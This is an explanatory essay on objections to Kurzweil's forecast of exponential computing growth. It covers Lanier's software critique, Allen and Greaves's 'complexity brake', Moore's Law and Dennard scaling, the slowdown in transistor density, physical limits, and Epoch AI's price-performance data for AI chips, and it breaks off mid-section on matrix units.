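# Objections to exponential growth in information technology: the end of Moore's Law, stagnant software and the complexity of the brain

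## The growth claim and the three objections to it

The cost of computing has fallen steeply for more than a century, and since about 2000 several forecasters have cited this trend to argue that machines will match human intelligence within a few decades. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who worked for years on speech recognition. He expects machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence and transform society by about 2045, an event he calls the singularity. His critics mostly answer that chips will stop improving, that software does not improve along with chips, or that the brain is too complicated to understand or copy.

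Kurzweil sorts the criticisms in much the same way. In the abstract of a talk he gave at Harvard in June 2010, reprinted by Science 2.0, he promised to answer critics who think that "software is stuck in the mud", who doubt that hardware will keep improving, or who think the brain is too complex. He also listed the complaints that software cannot think or be conscious and that the new technologies are too dangerous. Someone could accept these last two and still agree with every date in Kurzweil's forecast, because they concern what a machine could be and whether people ought to build it.

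### Exponential growth and the law of accelerating returns

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double. Suppose $1,000 buys one unit of computing speed today and the doubling time is two years. The same money buys 2 units after two years, 32 after ten and 1,024 after twenty. If the amount instead rose by one unit every two years, $1,000 would buy only 11 units after twenty years. In general, a quantity that starts at X and doubles every T years reaches X × 2^(t/T) after t years.

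*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the instructions per second per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century to show that computing has grown exponentially. The points curve upward on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant exponential rate would make a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time Kurzweil wrote.

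Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last part of that record. Kurzweil counts five technologies: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, then computers built from relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, and finally integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off near its limits. When engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further without losing the vacuum, transistors replaced them.

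The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that such handovers keep the price-performance of information technology (computing speed per dollar, adjusted for inflation) growing exponentially, even though no single technology sustains that growth. His forecast therefore included the end of Moore's Law from the start. He wrote in 2001 that it would come by 2019, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to follow.

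Why should a successor always turn up? Kurzweil's answer is feedback, and he gives a small model of it. Let V be computing speed per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because designers use today's computers to design the next ones. Then W grows at a rate proportional to itself (dW/dt = kW), and the solution is exponential. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which Kurzweil calls "double" exponential growth. (The formula he prints for this case, read literally, has only the square of time in the exponent and grows more slowly than that. His equations do give the double exponential.)

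The exponential result depends mostly on the assumption about W. If each advance in design takes more computing than the one before, so that W grows at a rate proportional to the square root of V, then W rises only as the square of time rather than exponentially. The algebra cannot show which assumption is right.

Kurzweil used the curve to predict dates. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for a human brain, and estimated that $1,000 would buy that much around 2023. He pointed out that even a large error in the brain figure moves the date by only a few years. At one doubling a year, a tenfold error moves it by a little over three. An error in the doubling time matters much more, because if doubling takes three years instead of one, every wait in the forecast triples.

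Critics often bring up rabbits in Australia, which multiplied exponentially until food and space ran out. Kurzweil replies that innovation depends on better tools and human ingenuity, which do not run out in the same way, and that computing will not approach the physical limits of matter and energy this century. But in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, part of an exchange with the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) accepts that a forecaster may extend an exponential line only after checking that technologies to support it are available and will not saturate.

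### Lanier on software

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000), a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the belief that Moore's Law will speed up growth in the quality of information systems as well as their quantity. He accepted the exponential growth of hardware, and thought that a machine a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. But someone has to write the software that starts machines improving themselves, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could do it. He wrote that programs were getting slower and more bloated as processors got faster, and that they were so brittle that a small mismatch could break the whole program.

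Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that programs would evolve intelligence once they had enough computing power. Lanier objected that in every known case, the parts of a system that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug, but they would need a very long time to evolve into owls. He thought the most important question for the forecasts was whether software is unwieldy because of human error or by its nature. He expected that if hardware improved rapidly for decades while software stayed mediocre, the result would be "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone works to keep computers running.

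Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, disputed the description. He said that programs that land aircraft and monitor hospital patients rarely fail, and that software feels slow because users keep asking it to do more. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles every year. Over twenty years, those rates give a tenfold gain in productivity and a millionfold gain in hardware. Kurzweil's own figures therefore show the gap that bothered Lanier, and a forecast that relied on programmers to write intelligence line by line would be hard to defend.

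His forecast relied instead on getting the software by reverse engineering the brain. He agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", but he expected neuroscientists to have detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and engineers to turn the models into programs. As an early success he cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. A speech recognition system that used Watts's model as its front end could pick out one speaker against background sound. The proposal answers Lanier's charge that believers in the forecast had no plan for the software. It also makes the forecast depend on brain science rather than programming, and the next critics objected on that ground.

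### Allen and Greaves on the brain

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument, which starts from the claim that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software could come from understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves thought none of these likely by 2045. They argued that neuroscience progresses irregularly and that each advance reveals more complexity to explain, which they called the "complexity brake". Scanning a brain to copy it would not avoid this problem, because building the copy would still require knowing how the scanned parts behave. They saw no exponential improvement in AI built from scratch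 and expected the same brake to apply to it.

AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, pointed out a weakness in this argument. Allen and Greaves offered no measure of progress in either field. Even if progress is slow and the goal is far off, the goal may still be reached by 2045. Ruling that out requires some estimate of how fast the field is moving and how far it has to go.

Kurzweil replied the following week in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011). He complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kurzweil had written to answer these criticisms. He also pointed to measured gains in algorithms and argued that the human genome is too small to hold a design as complicated as Allen and Greaves feared.

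Allen and Greaves remarked that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, and that such "laws" work until they don't. Kurzweil replied that many scientific laws describe the combined result of events that nobody can predict individually. Each particle of a gas moves at random, yet physicists can use thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the gas as a whole very precisely. Similarly, he said, individual projects succeed or fail unpredictably while price-performance follows a regular path.

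The comparison with a gas explains why the curve is smooth. When many independent events add up, their random variations largely cancel, and the more events there are, the smaller the fluctuations are relative to the total. The comparison gives much less reason to think that the curve will continue, because that depends on the average contribution per event staying the same, which averaging can't guarantee. When steam is cooled at constant pressure, for example, its volume shrinks smoothly until it condenses and the gas laws stop applying, although the molecules still move at random. Chip projects are also less independent than gas particles. They share the same physics and many of the same suppliers, so a single obstacle can delay all of them.

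The case for continued exponential growth therefore has to rest on the historical record, and Kurzweil cites only four handovers between technologies. In a broader test, researchers gathered costs and production levels for 62 technologies, from aluminium to beer, and checked how well several formulas would have predicted later costs from earlier data. MIT News reported that a generalised Moore's Law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, was one of the two best. Wright's Law, which dates from 1936, did slightly better. Under this law, each one per cent increase in an industry's cumulative production brings a fixed percentage improvement in efficiency. The two formulas are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially, as it tended to do in these industries. If production levels off, Wright's Law predicts that the exponential fall in cost will end too, while the generalised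 Moore's Law predicts that it will continue.

There is evidence that such trends tend to persist, and a hint of what would end them. But one technology's rate of growth does not necessarily carry over to another. Vaclav Smil warned in IEEE Spectrum that the doubling time of transistor density is no guide to progress in food, energy or transport, and the same caution applies to brain science. The remark that laws work until they don't is true of every trend, including those that will last another century. So Allen and Greaves needed a reason for this one to fail before 2045, and they offered the complexity brake.

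### What each objection does to a forecast

Kurzweil's forecast requires enough hardware, software that can use it, and a source of knowledge about how intelligence works. People who expect chips to stop improving deny that there will be enough hardware. Lanier accepts that there will be, but denies that software will be able to use it. Allen and Greaves concentrate on the knowledge. Answering one objection can leave the others unanswered. For example, even if Moore's Law had held perfectly, that would not have refuted Lanier.

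The objections also differ in how they would affect a forecast date. Suppose the buyer with $1,000 needs 1,024 units of speed for some task. If speed doubles every two years, the buyer can do the task in year twenty. If growth slows to a doubling every three years, the wait is thirty years. If growth stops after ten years, the buyer has 32 units and can never do the task on that budget. On Lanier's planet of helpdesks, the 1,024 units arrive in year twenty as forecast, but the task remains undone because nobody has the program. Evidence that growth has slowed is often presented as though it showed that growth had stopped, even though slower growth would delay this task by only ten years.

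To keep these cases apart it helps to count computing in a standard unit. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs each second. Kurzweil's model multiplies spending by computing per dollar. Forecasters of AI add a factor for better programs:

**E = S × H × A**

Here S is spending in dollars and H is price-performance in FLOP/s per dollar, so S × H is the raw speed that the money buys. A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a starting year, and it doubles if a new method gets the same result with half the operations. E, the product of all three, is effective compute. Multiplying E by the running time gives the total number of effective FLOP.

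Because the factors multiply, their growth compounds. If each of the three doubled every two years, for example, E would grow eightfold in two years, doubling every eight months. If chips then stopped improving, H would stay flat, but E would still grow fourfold in two years, doubling every year. This slower growth would continue as long as investors kept raising S and researchers kept raising A. Spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely, so at some point growth would have to come from A alone, and E would double every two years.

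If the software objection means that programs do not become more efficient, it concerns A in the formula. Lanier goes further and doubts that more computing of any kind leads to better software. The brain objection, which has no term in the formula, concerns how large E must be before a machine matches a person, and whether any E is large enough while nobody understands how intelligence works.

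## Transistor scaling from 1965 to 2026

People use the name "Moore's Law" for at least four trends in chips: more transistors per unit of area, higher clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes each second), lower cost per transistor and less energy per operation. All four improved together until about 2005 but have since diverged, so a critic who says Moore's Law is over can be right about one and wrong about another.

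### Moore's two papers

Gordon Moore first forecast the growth in components per chip while running research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also makes a defect more likely. Beyond a certain number, the manufacturer has to discard so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the number that minimized cost per component was about 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975.

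According to the Computer History Museum, Moore based his 1965 forecast on a line drawn through five data points from 1959 to 1964. The forecast held up well enough that ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, could analyze the sources of the growth. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) splits a roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had let manufacturers fit about 32 times as much into a given area. Together these account for a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning that designers had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and on gaps between components.

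In 1975, Moore expected cleverer design to increase the number of components per chip by at most another factor of four, because the newest memory chips were already so tightly packed. He saw no reason for the other two sources of growth, larger chips and smaller components, to slow down, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. The familiar version of Moore's Law is therefore already slower than the original. As with the factors of effective compute, losing one source of growth slowed overall progress but didn't stop it.

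Chip area has since reached a limit as well. Jacobs explains in *The microchip era may be ending* that the machines used to print circuits onto silicon cannot expose a single chip larger than about 800 square millimetres. Manufacturers can join several chips in one package, but they can fit more transistors onto a chip of that size only by packing them more densely.

Moore's forecast was also about cost from the beginning. He was counting the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, so a denser chip that cost far more per component would not have fulfilled the forecast. Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's Law still includes the condition that the number of transistors doubles "with minimal rise in cost".

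### Dennard scaling

Moore remarked in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit of area. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the rule now called Dennard scaling.

A transistor on a chip is a switch, and each time it switches it has to charge or discharge a small amount of wiring. The power this takes is

**P = C V² f**

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the wiring holds per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switchings per second. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, considered what happens if engineers divide every dimension of the transistor by a factor k and divide the voltage by k too. The capacitance falls by k. The transistor also switches k times faster, because it has less charge to move. The new power per transistor is

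**P′ = (C/k) × (V/k)² × (k f) = P/k²**

Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its old area, so k² times as many fit on the chip. The two factors cancel, so power per unit of area stays the same. To test the rule, the IBM group built transistors with an insulating layer one-fifth the normal thickness. When they divided the voltages and currents by five, the small transistors behaved much like the large ones.

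A typical new generation of chips shrank the dimensions of each transistor by a factor of k = 1.4. Manufacturers could then fit about twice as many transistors on a chip and run them 1.4 times faster without the chip giving off more heat. All four trends improved together, so for decades the industry had little reason to distinguish them.

Now suppose that engineers shrink the transistor but cannot lower the voltage. The power per transistor becomes

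**P′ = (C/k) × V² × (k f) = P**

so it does not fall at all. There are still k² times as many transistors in each unit of area, and the power per unit of area rises by k². For k = 1.4 that is a factor of 1.96 in a single generation. After five generations it is a factor of about 29, and a chip that used to run at 100 watts would need nearly 2,900. Engineers can soften this by leaving the clock speed alone, in which case the power per unit of area rises by 1.4 per generation instead of 1.96. They can also leave part of the chip switched off.

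The energy for one switching, C V², also falls by a factor of k³, or about 2.7, per generation under Dennard's rule, but only by k, or 1.4, if the voltage is fixed. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC gave almost the same figures for real chips, saying that performance per watt improved 2.8 times per generation while voltages were falling and about 1.3 times after they stopped.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

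A transistor that is off still lets a little current through, because some electrons have enough energy to cross the energy barrier that blocks the rest. The spread of electron energies depends on temperature. At room temperature it corresponds to about 26 millivolts, however small the transistor is.

The height of the barrier is the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) estimates that leakage current grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts cut from the threshold. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, which kept leakage negligible. Halving the threshold to 400 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about 10,000. Engineers could not avoid this leakage by lowering only the supply voltage, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold.

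Leakage grew exponentially for a long time without mattering, because it started so low. By the 90-nanometre generation, in the early 2000s, it had begun to affect chips' total power. In October 2003, ACM Queue's *Getting Gigascale Chips* put leakage at close to half of a chip's total power and explained that lowering the supply voltage further no longer makes sense once leakage reaches that share.

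Dennard and colleagues saw the problem in 1974. They wrote that a transistor's behaviour below its threshold voltage does not scale, and that designers of chips for room temperature would have to accept this. They were mainly worried about memory chips, which lose their data if too much current leaks away. About thirty years later, this exception came to matter more than the scaling rule.

Processor designers had meanwhile made the heat worse. They raised clock speeds faster than transistors were speeding up, by giving the processor less to do in each clock cycle. At the end of the 1980s a cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays, and by 2003–2004 it lasted 12 to 25. In a National Research Council comparison that assumed both designs used the same transistors, Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times faster than its older i486 but used 23 times as much power. Air cooling can remove only about 130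 watts from a processor, and by the early 2000s the fastest chips were close to that limit.

Clock speeds then levelled off. Single-processor performance, which had grown by more than 50 per cent a year for sixteen years, now grew much more slowly. Manufacturers used their additional transistors to put more processors, or "cores", on each chip, and Horowitz (2014) notes that they reduced clock speeds to limit power consumption. This works because power consumption rises faster than speed. In the Intel designs, it was proportional to performance raised to the exponent 1.73. At that rate, a core half as fast needs only 30 per cent of the power, so two of them can do the work of the original with 60 per cent.

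But the two slower cores can replace the fast one only if a programmer can divide the work between them. People who said around 2005 that the great gains were over were largely right about programs that must run one step at a time. The change affected forecasts like Kurzweil's less, because they concern total operations per second, which many slow cores can supply as well as one fast core.

### Density since 2010

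Transistors kept getting denser after clock speeds stalled, but the pace has slowed. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, is building a database of processors with colleagues at MIT. In *What's next for computing?* (2026), he compared the average number of transistors on processors from each year between 1975 and 2025 with a line that doubles every two years. He concluded that "Moore's law is definitely slowing". His graph covers general-purpose processors and leaves out the chips that run most AI.

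The slowdown is most severe in SRAM, the fast memory that sits on the same chip as the processor. An SRAM cell stores one bit, usually with six transistors. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, needed about 0.027 square micrometres for a cell in its 7-nanometre generation and about 0.021 in its 5-nanometre generation. In N3E, the mainstream version of its 3-nanometre generation, a cell still took about 0.021, although logic circuits had become considerably denser. Designers had already packed these cells tightly. Very small transistors also differ slightly from one another, which makes a smaller cell less reliable. Memory fills much of a modern processor, so when its cells do not shrink, the number of transistors on a chip grows less than logic density does.

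The names of the generations hide the slowdown. Nothing in a "2-nanometre" chip measures 2 nanometres. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) calls the names industry marketing and explains which distances to use instead. The gate pitch, the distance from the middle of one transistor's gate to the middle of the next, is about 48 nanometres in the 2-nanometre generation, and the closest wires are about 22 nanometres apart. Engineers build logic out of standard cells, small blocks that each perform a simple function. Multiplying the gate pitch by the height of a cell gives a rough measure of the area that logic needs.

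Those two distances can be used to calculate how fast the industry expects density to grow. Imec, a Belgian research centre that develops processes with the major chipmakers, published a new roadmap in May 2026. The dates and dimensions below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, and the last column gives the product of the two dimensions. "A14" stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres.

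| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Area (nm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 | 132 | 6,336 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 |

If the node names were real lengths, going from 2 nanometres to 0.3 would make logic 44 times denser. The area in the table shrinks by a factor of 3.2 from 2026 to 2038, which means density doubles about every seven years. If it doubled every two years, it would grow by a factor of 64. Accounts of the earlier pace vary, but all of those given here are much faster than the pace imec expects. Wccftech reports that logic density grew by 50 per cent a year from 1998 to 2010, which would be a doubling about every 20 months.

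Most of the remaining gain comes from changing the transistor's shape. In the chips of the 2010s, current ran through an upright fin of silicon with the gate wrapped around three sides. The newest chips use nanosheets, thin horizontal layers that the gate surrounds completely, which lets it shut off the current better. Chips need two complementary types of transistor, which have always sat side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, stacks one type on top of the other, saving the space between them. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* projects that the design will be introduced in the A7 generation, after nanosheets have been extended as far as A10. Imec demonstrated a working device in 2024. It also expects a version of the CFET to help SRAM cells shrink, according to its *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*.

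Making a working device in a laboratory is much easier than manufacturing billions of them cheaply, and imec has been pushing back its dates. In February 2023 it expected to reach 2 ångströms by 2036, with a new generation every two to two and a half years. Its 2026 roadmap puts the same generation around 2041, five years later.

Cost per transistor is harder to reduce for the same reason. It equals the cost of processing an area of silicon divided by the number of transistors in that area. When density doubled with each generation, transistors still became cheaper even if processing became considerably more expensive. In most steps of imec's roadmap, density grows by only 22 to 26 per cent, so a rise of about a quarter in processing costs would cancel the saving. Van Gerven (2024) reports in *CMOS goes 3D* that costs are rising, and that the gains in power and performance from each generation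 have been shrinking for more than a decade.

### More researchers for each doubling

While chip density was still doubling on schedule, each doubling was taking more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treated a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by each researcher's contribution to that rate. Chip density had grown at a roughly steady exponential rate since the early 1970s, but the number of researchers needed to sustain it had risen more than 18-fold, so each contributed about an eighteenth as much as before. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), covering an earlier version of the paper, puts the decline in each researcher's contribution at 6.8 per cent a year.

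Bloom and colleagues argue that transistor counts kept growing exponentially because the industry added researchers fast enough to offset their falling productivity. Productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, so the industry had to double the number of researchers about every ten years. No industry can do that forever, since it would eventually need to employ everyone. This objection to exponential growth is economic and does not depend on a physical barrier.

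An 18-fold rise in research effort over about 21 doublings of transistor density means that each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the last. If that continued with a fixed number of researchers, the doubling time would increase from two years to nearly four over the next five doublings, so density would keep growing but no longer exponentially.

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* found it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it should be no surprise that it takes more people. This is a good objection to the phrase "harder to find", since a researcher today adds far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971 did. But it does not help a forecaster who needs the exponential to continue, because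 that depends only on how much work the next doubling takes, and the amount has been rising.

The finding also bears on Kurzweil's feedback model, in which better computers help designers build the next ones. Chip designers in the 2010s had far better computers than those in 1971, which surely helped, but the industry still needed 18 times as many designers to keep density doubling. Kurzweil did allow for rising spending, and spending did rise. His forecast then depends on investors continuing to pay more for each doubling.

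### Earlier predictions of the end

Defenders of exponential growth often point out that people have been announcing the end of Moore's Law for about as long as it has existed. Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead at Caltech made an early and careful attempt to find the limit. In *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics* (1972), they calculated how small a transistor could get before its insulating layer broke down or current punched through the device, and concluded that chips might eventually hold 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre. Nvidia's largest processors now have up to 208 billion transistors on two chips of about 8 square centimetres each, or roughly 13 billion per square centimetre, more than a hundred times the upper estimate.

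Hoeneisen and Mead based their estimate of how far transistors could shrink on the physics of the 1972 design. Such estimates prove too low when engineers find a better design, as they later did. In a retrospective quoted by Rambus, Intel's Mark Bohr conceded that Dennard's simple rules no longer sufficed and listed what had replaced them, including strained silicon, metal gates and transistors with several gates.

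Kurzweil also expected Moore's Law to end by 2019. He was about right if he meant that density would no longer double every two years, but wrong if he meant that transistors would stop shrinking, since manufacturers are still introducing denser chips in 2026.

Other warnings came true. Moore was right in 1975 that the doubling time would lengthen, and Dennard's group was right about leakage. The industry projected in its 2009 roadmap, which the National Research Council cites, that the clock speeds of the fastest processors would at most double each decade, and they have since grown at about that rate or more slowly. These forecasters each chose a specific quantity and could explain what limited it.

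The failed predictions are also weaker evidence of continued scaling than they seem. A trend ends only once, so if people keep predicting its end, nearly all the predictions will be wrong even if the last one is right. The failures show that engineers have been good at getting around obstacles, but not that a way around the next one exists or will be cheap enough to use.

### The distance to the physical limits

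Another reply to the hardware objection is that physics permits much better computers than today's. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Modern transistors use femtojoules to switch, according to *Physics World*, and one femtojoule is about 350,000 times Landauer's minimum. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an analysis in *MIT Technology Review*, similarly puts the energy use of today's chips at less than a million times this minimum.

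Reducing the energy per switching operation by a factor of 350,000 takes only about 18 halvings. At one halving every two years, chips would reach Landauer's minimum in under forty years. In principle, a computer could use less than this minimum by never erasing information, since Landauer's result applies only to erasure. This approach, called reversible computing, remains a research topic.

The limit on speed is much further away. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how quickly it can change from one state to another, and Lloyd counted all the energy in a kilogram of matter, using E = mc². Newsroom America puts the gap between current technology and this limit at roughly 35 orders of magnitude.

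These calculations refute the claim that computing is about to reach the limits of physics. But they give only an upper bound, and don't establish what engineers can build. Airliners fly at about 250 metres per second, less than a millionth of the speed of light and hardly faster than in the 1960s, because drag, fuel and noise limit their speed. Lloyd's laptop is an extreme case, because it would have to turn its entire mass into usable energy to reach his figure, and nobody knows how to build such a machine.

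The transistor also has practical limits far above Landauer's limit. Leakage keeps its voltage from falling much further, and at a fixed voltage, switching energy can fall only as fast as capacitance. Engineers would probably need a different kind of switch to get close to Landauer's limit. The National Research Council warned in 2011 that many of the proposed replacements also control electrons with an energy barrier, so they would have power limits too.

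### Kurzweil's three-dimensional chips

In 2001 Kurzweil gave flat chips another ten to fifteen years before three-dimensional circuits took over, which puts the change between 2011 and 2016.

Kurzweil named the right direction early, and the industry did begin to build upwards at about that time. Chipmakers adopted the upright fin in those years, and they now stack memory and processors in the same package. In *Scaling to stacking, chipmakers look beyond Moore's Law to boost computing*, Shivam describes two current methods. TSMC bonds whole wafers together, while Intel's Foveros stacks smaller chips, which lets manufacturers make each one with a different process. Newsroom America reported that IBM presented a prototype in June 2026 that doubles transistor density with a design it calls a "nanostack".

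But three-dimensional chips did not replace flat ones on his schedule. Most transistors in a 2026 processor still lie in a single layer. When manufacturers stack chips, they usually make each layer separately and then connect the layers. Shivam points out that these vertical connections are far sparser than the wiring within a layer. Imec does not expect mass-produced chips to stack individual transistors until about 2033.

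Heat is a more basic difficulty with stacking. In 1965, Moore expected chips with tens of thousands of components to stay cool because they were flat, which put a cooling surface close to every source of heat. Ten stacked layers of working transistors produce about ten times the heat of one layer, but that heat has to leave through roughly the same surface. The total heat would not rise if each layer used a tenth of the energy, but the energy per switching has shrunk only slowly since voltages stopped falling. Memory suits stacking better than processors do because most of its cells are idle at any moment.

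The law of accelerating returns also requires a successor to keep up the exponential pace, and stacking has not done this for density. Even with stacked transistors, Imec's roadmap projects that the area of a logic cell will halve only about every seven years. If computing per dollar depended on density alone, ten doublings would take about seventy years instead of twenty. But it also depends on how much useful work designers get from each transistor, and they have found much room for improvement in chips built for AI.

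## AI chips and computing per dollar

Most of the chips that train and run AI models descend from graphics processors, or GPUs, which Nvidia and other companies first designed to draw images for computer games. A GPU has thousands of small processing units that carry out the same operation on different numbers at once. Neural networks mostly use this kind of computation, so extra transistors make them faster even though clock speeds have stalled. Nvidia sells most of these chips, while Google and Amazon design their own.

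### Epoch AI's price-performance series

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on trends in AI, has calculated how much computing the buyers of AI chips got for their money in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It divides the combined speed of all the chips sold by the total paid for them:

**performance per dollar = Σ (speed of chip i × units sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units sold)**

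The average covers 24 types of chip, each weighted by its share of spending, so an excellent chip that few people buy hardly affects the result.

Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. To keep this from distorting the comparison, Epoch multiplies the operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 200 trillion on 8-bit numbers scores 1,600 trillion bit-operations per second either way.

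In constant 2025 dollars, the average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 × 10^12 by the end of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters rises by 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 per cent interval is 36 to 66 per cent a year, or a doubling every 2.3 to 1.4 years.

Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled in a year, as buyers switched from Nvidia's H100 and H200 to its Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300. The table gives Epoch's figure for each chip in its last quarter of sales.

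| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Spending, April–June 2024 ($bn) | Spending, October–December 2025 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.32 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | 18.9 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 0 | 32.0 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Others | 2.42 | 5.1 | 9.0 |

Nearly all the growth in the series therefore comes from one change of chip generation. Data ending in mid-2024 would have suggested that progress had almost stopped. Epoch calculated its interval by resampling the same twelve quarters, so the interval cannot account for the possibility that the next generation will bring a much smaller jump.

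A longer comparison lends some support to the growth rate in the quarterly series. Epoch estimates that a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, and delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold over nine years, or 49 per cent a year, the same rate as in the quarterly series.

In an earlier analysis of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the models that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, although Epoch suspected that this was partly because researchers had moved to better GPUs. Epoch also cited an AI Impacts estimate that performance per dollar for ordinary processors had grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or doubled every 2.3 years. These analyses counted operations without adjusting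 for the length of the numbers, and the analysis of 470 GPUs used 32-bit numbers throughout. A 32-bit measure leaves out the extra speed that AI developers get from shorter numbers, as Our World in Data notes in *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025).

So the slowdown in transistor density has not yet slowed the growth of computing per dollar. But there is little sign that this growth is speeding up, as Kurzweil's "double" exponential requires, since all of these doubling times are longer than the one year he gave in 2001.

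Epoch's figures also depend on prices, which include the seller's profit. The H100 is about three times as fast as the older A100 on 16-bit numbers, but at 2023 prices it delivered only 27 per cent more performance per dollar because Nvidia charged so much more for it. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, performance per dollar would jump without any improvement in the chips, but that gain could not be repeated once the margin was gone.

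### Where the gains come from

In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) attributes the growth in the 16-bit speed of AI chips to more transistors, better manufacturing and designs specialized for AI. He adds that special matrix units and shorter number formats brought gains beyond this trend.

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, where a matrix is a table of numbers. An ordinary processor fetches an instruction, reads two numbers, multiplies them and stores the result. Fetching the instruction and moving the numbers take far more energy than multiplying them. A matrix unit takes in two small blocks of numbers and does all the arithmetic for them on a single instruction. Multiplying two 4 × 4 blocks takes 64 multiplications, so the energy overhead of the instruction is spread over all 64. Nvidia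 introduced these units in 2017 in the V100, which was about six times as fast as the P100 on 16-bit matrices. Larger units reduce the overhead per multiplication further, but they save little once the arithmetic itself uses most of the energy.

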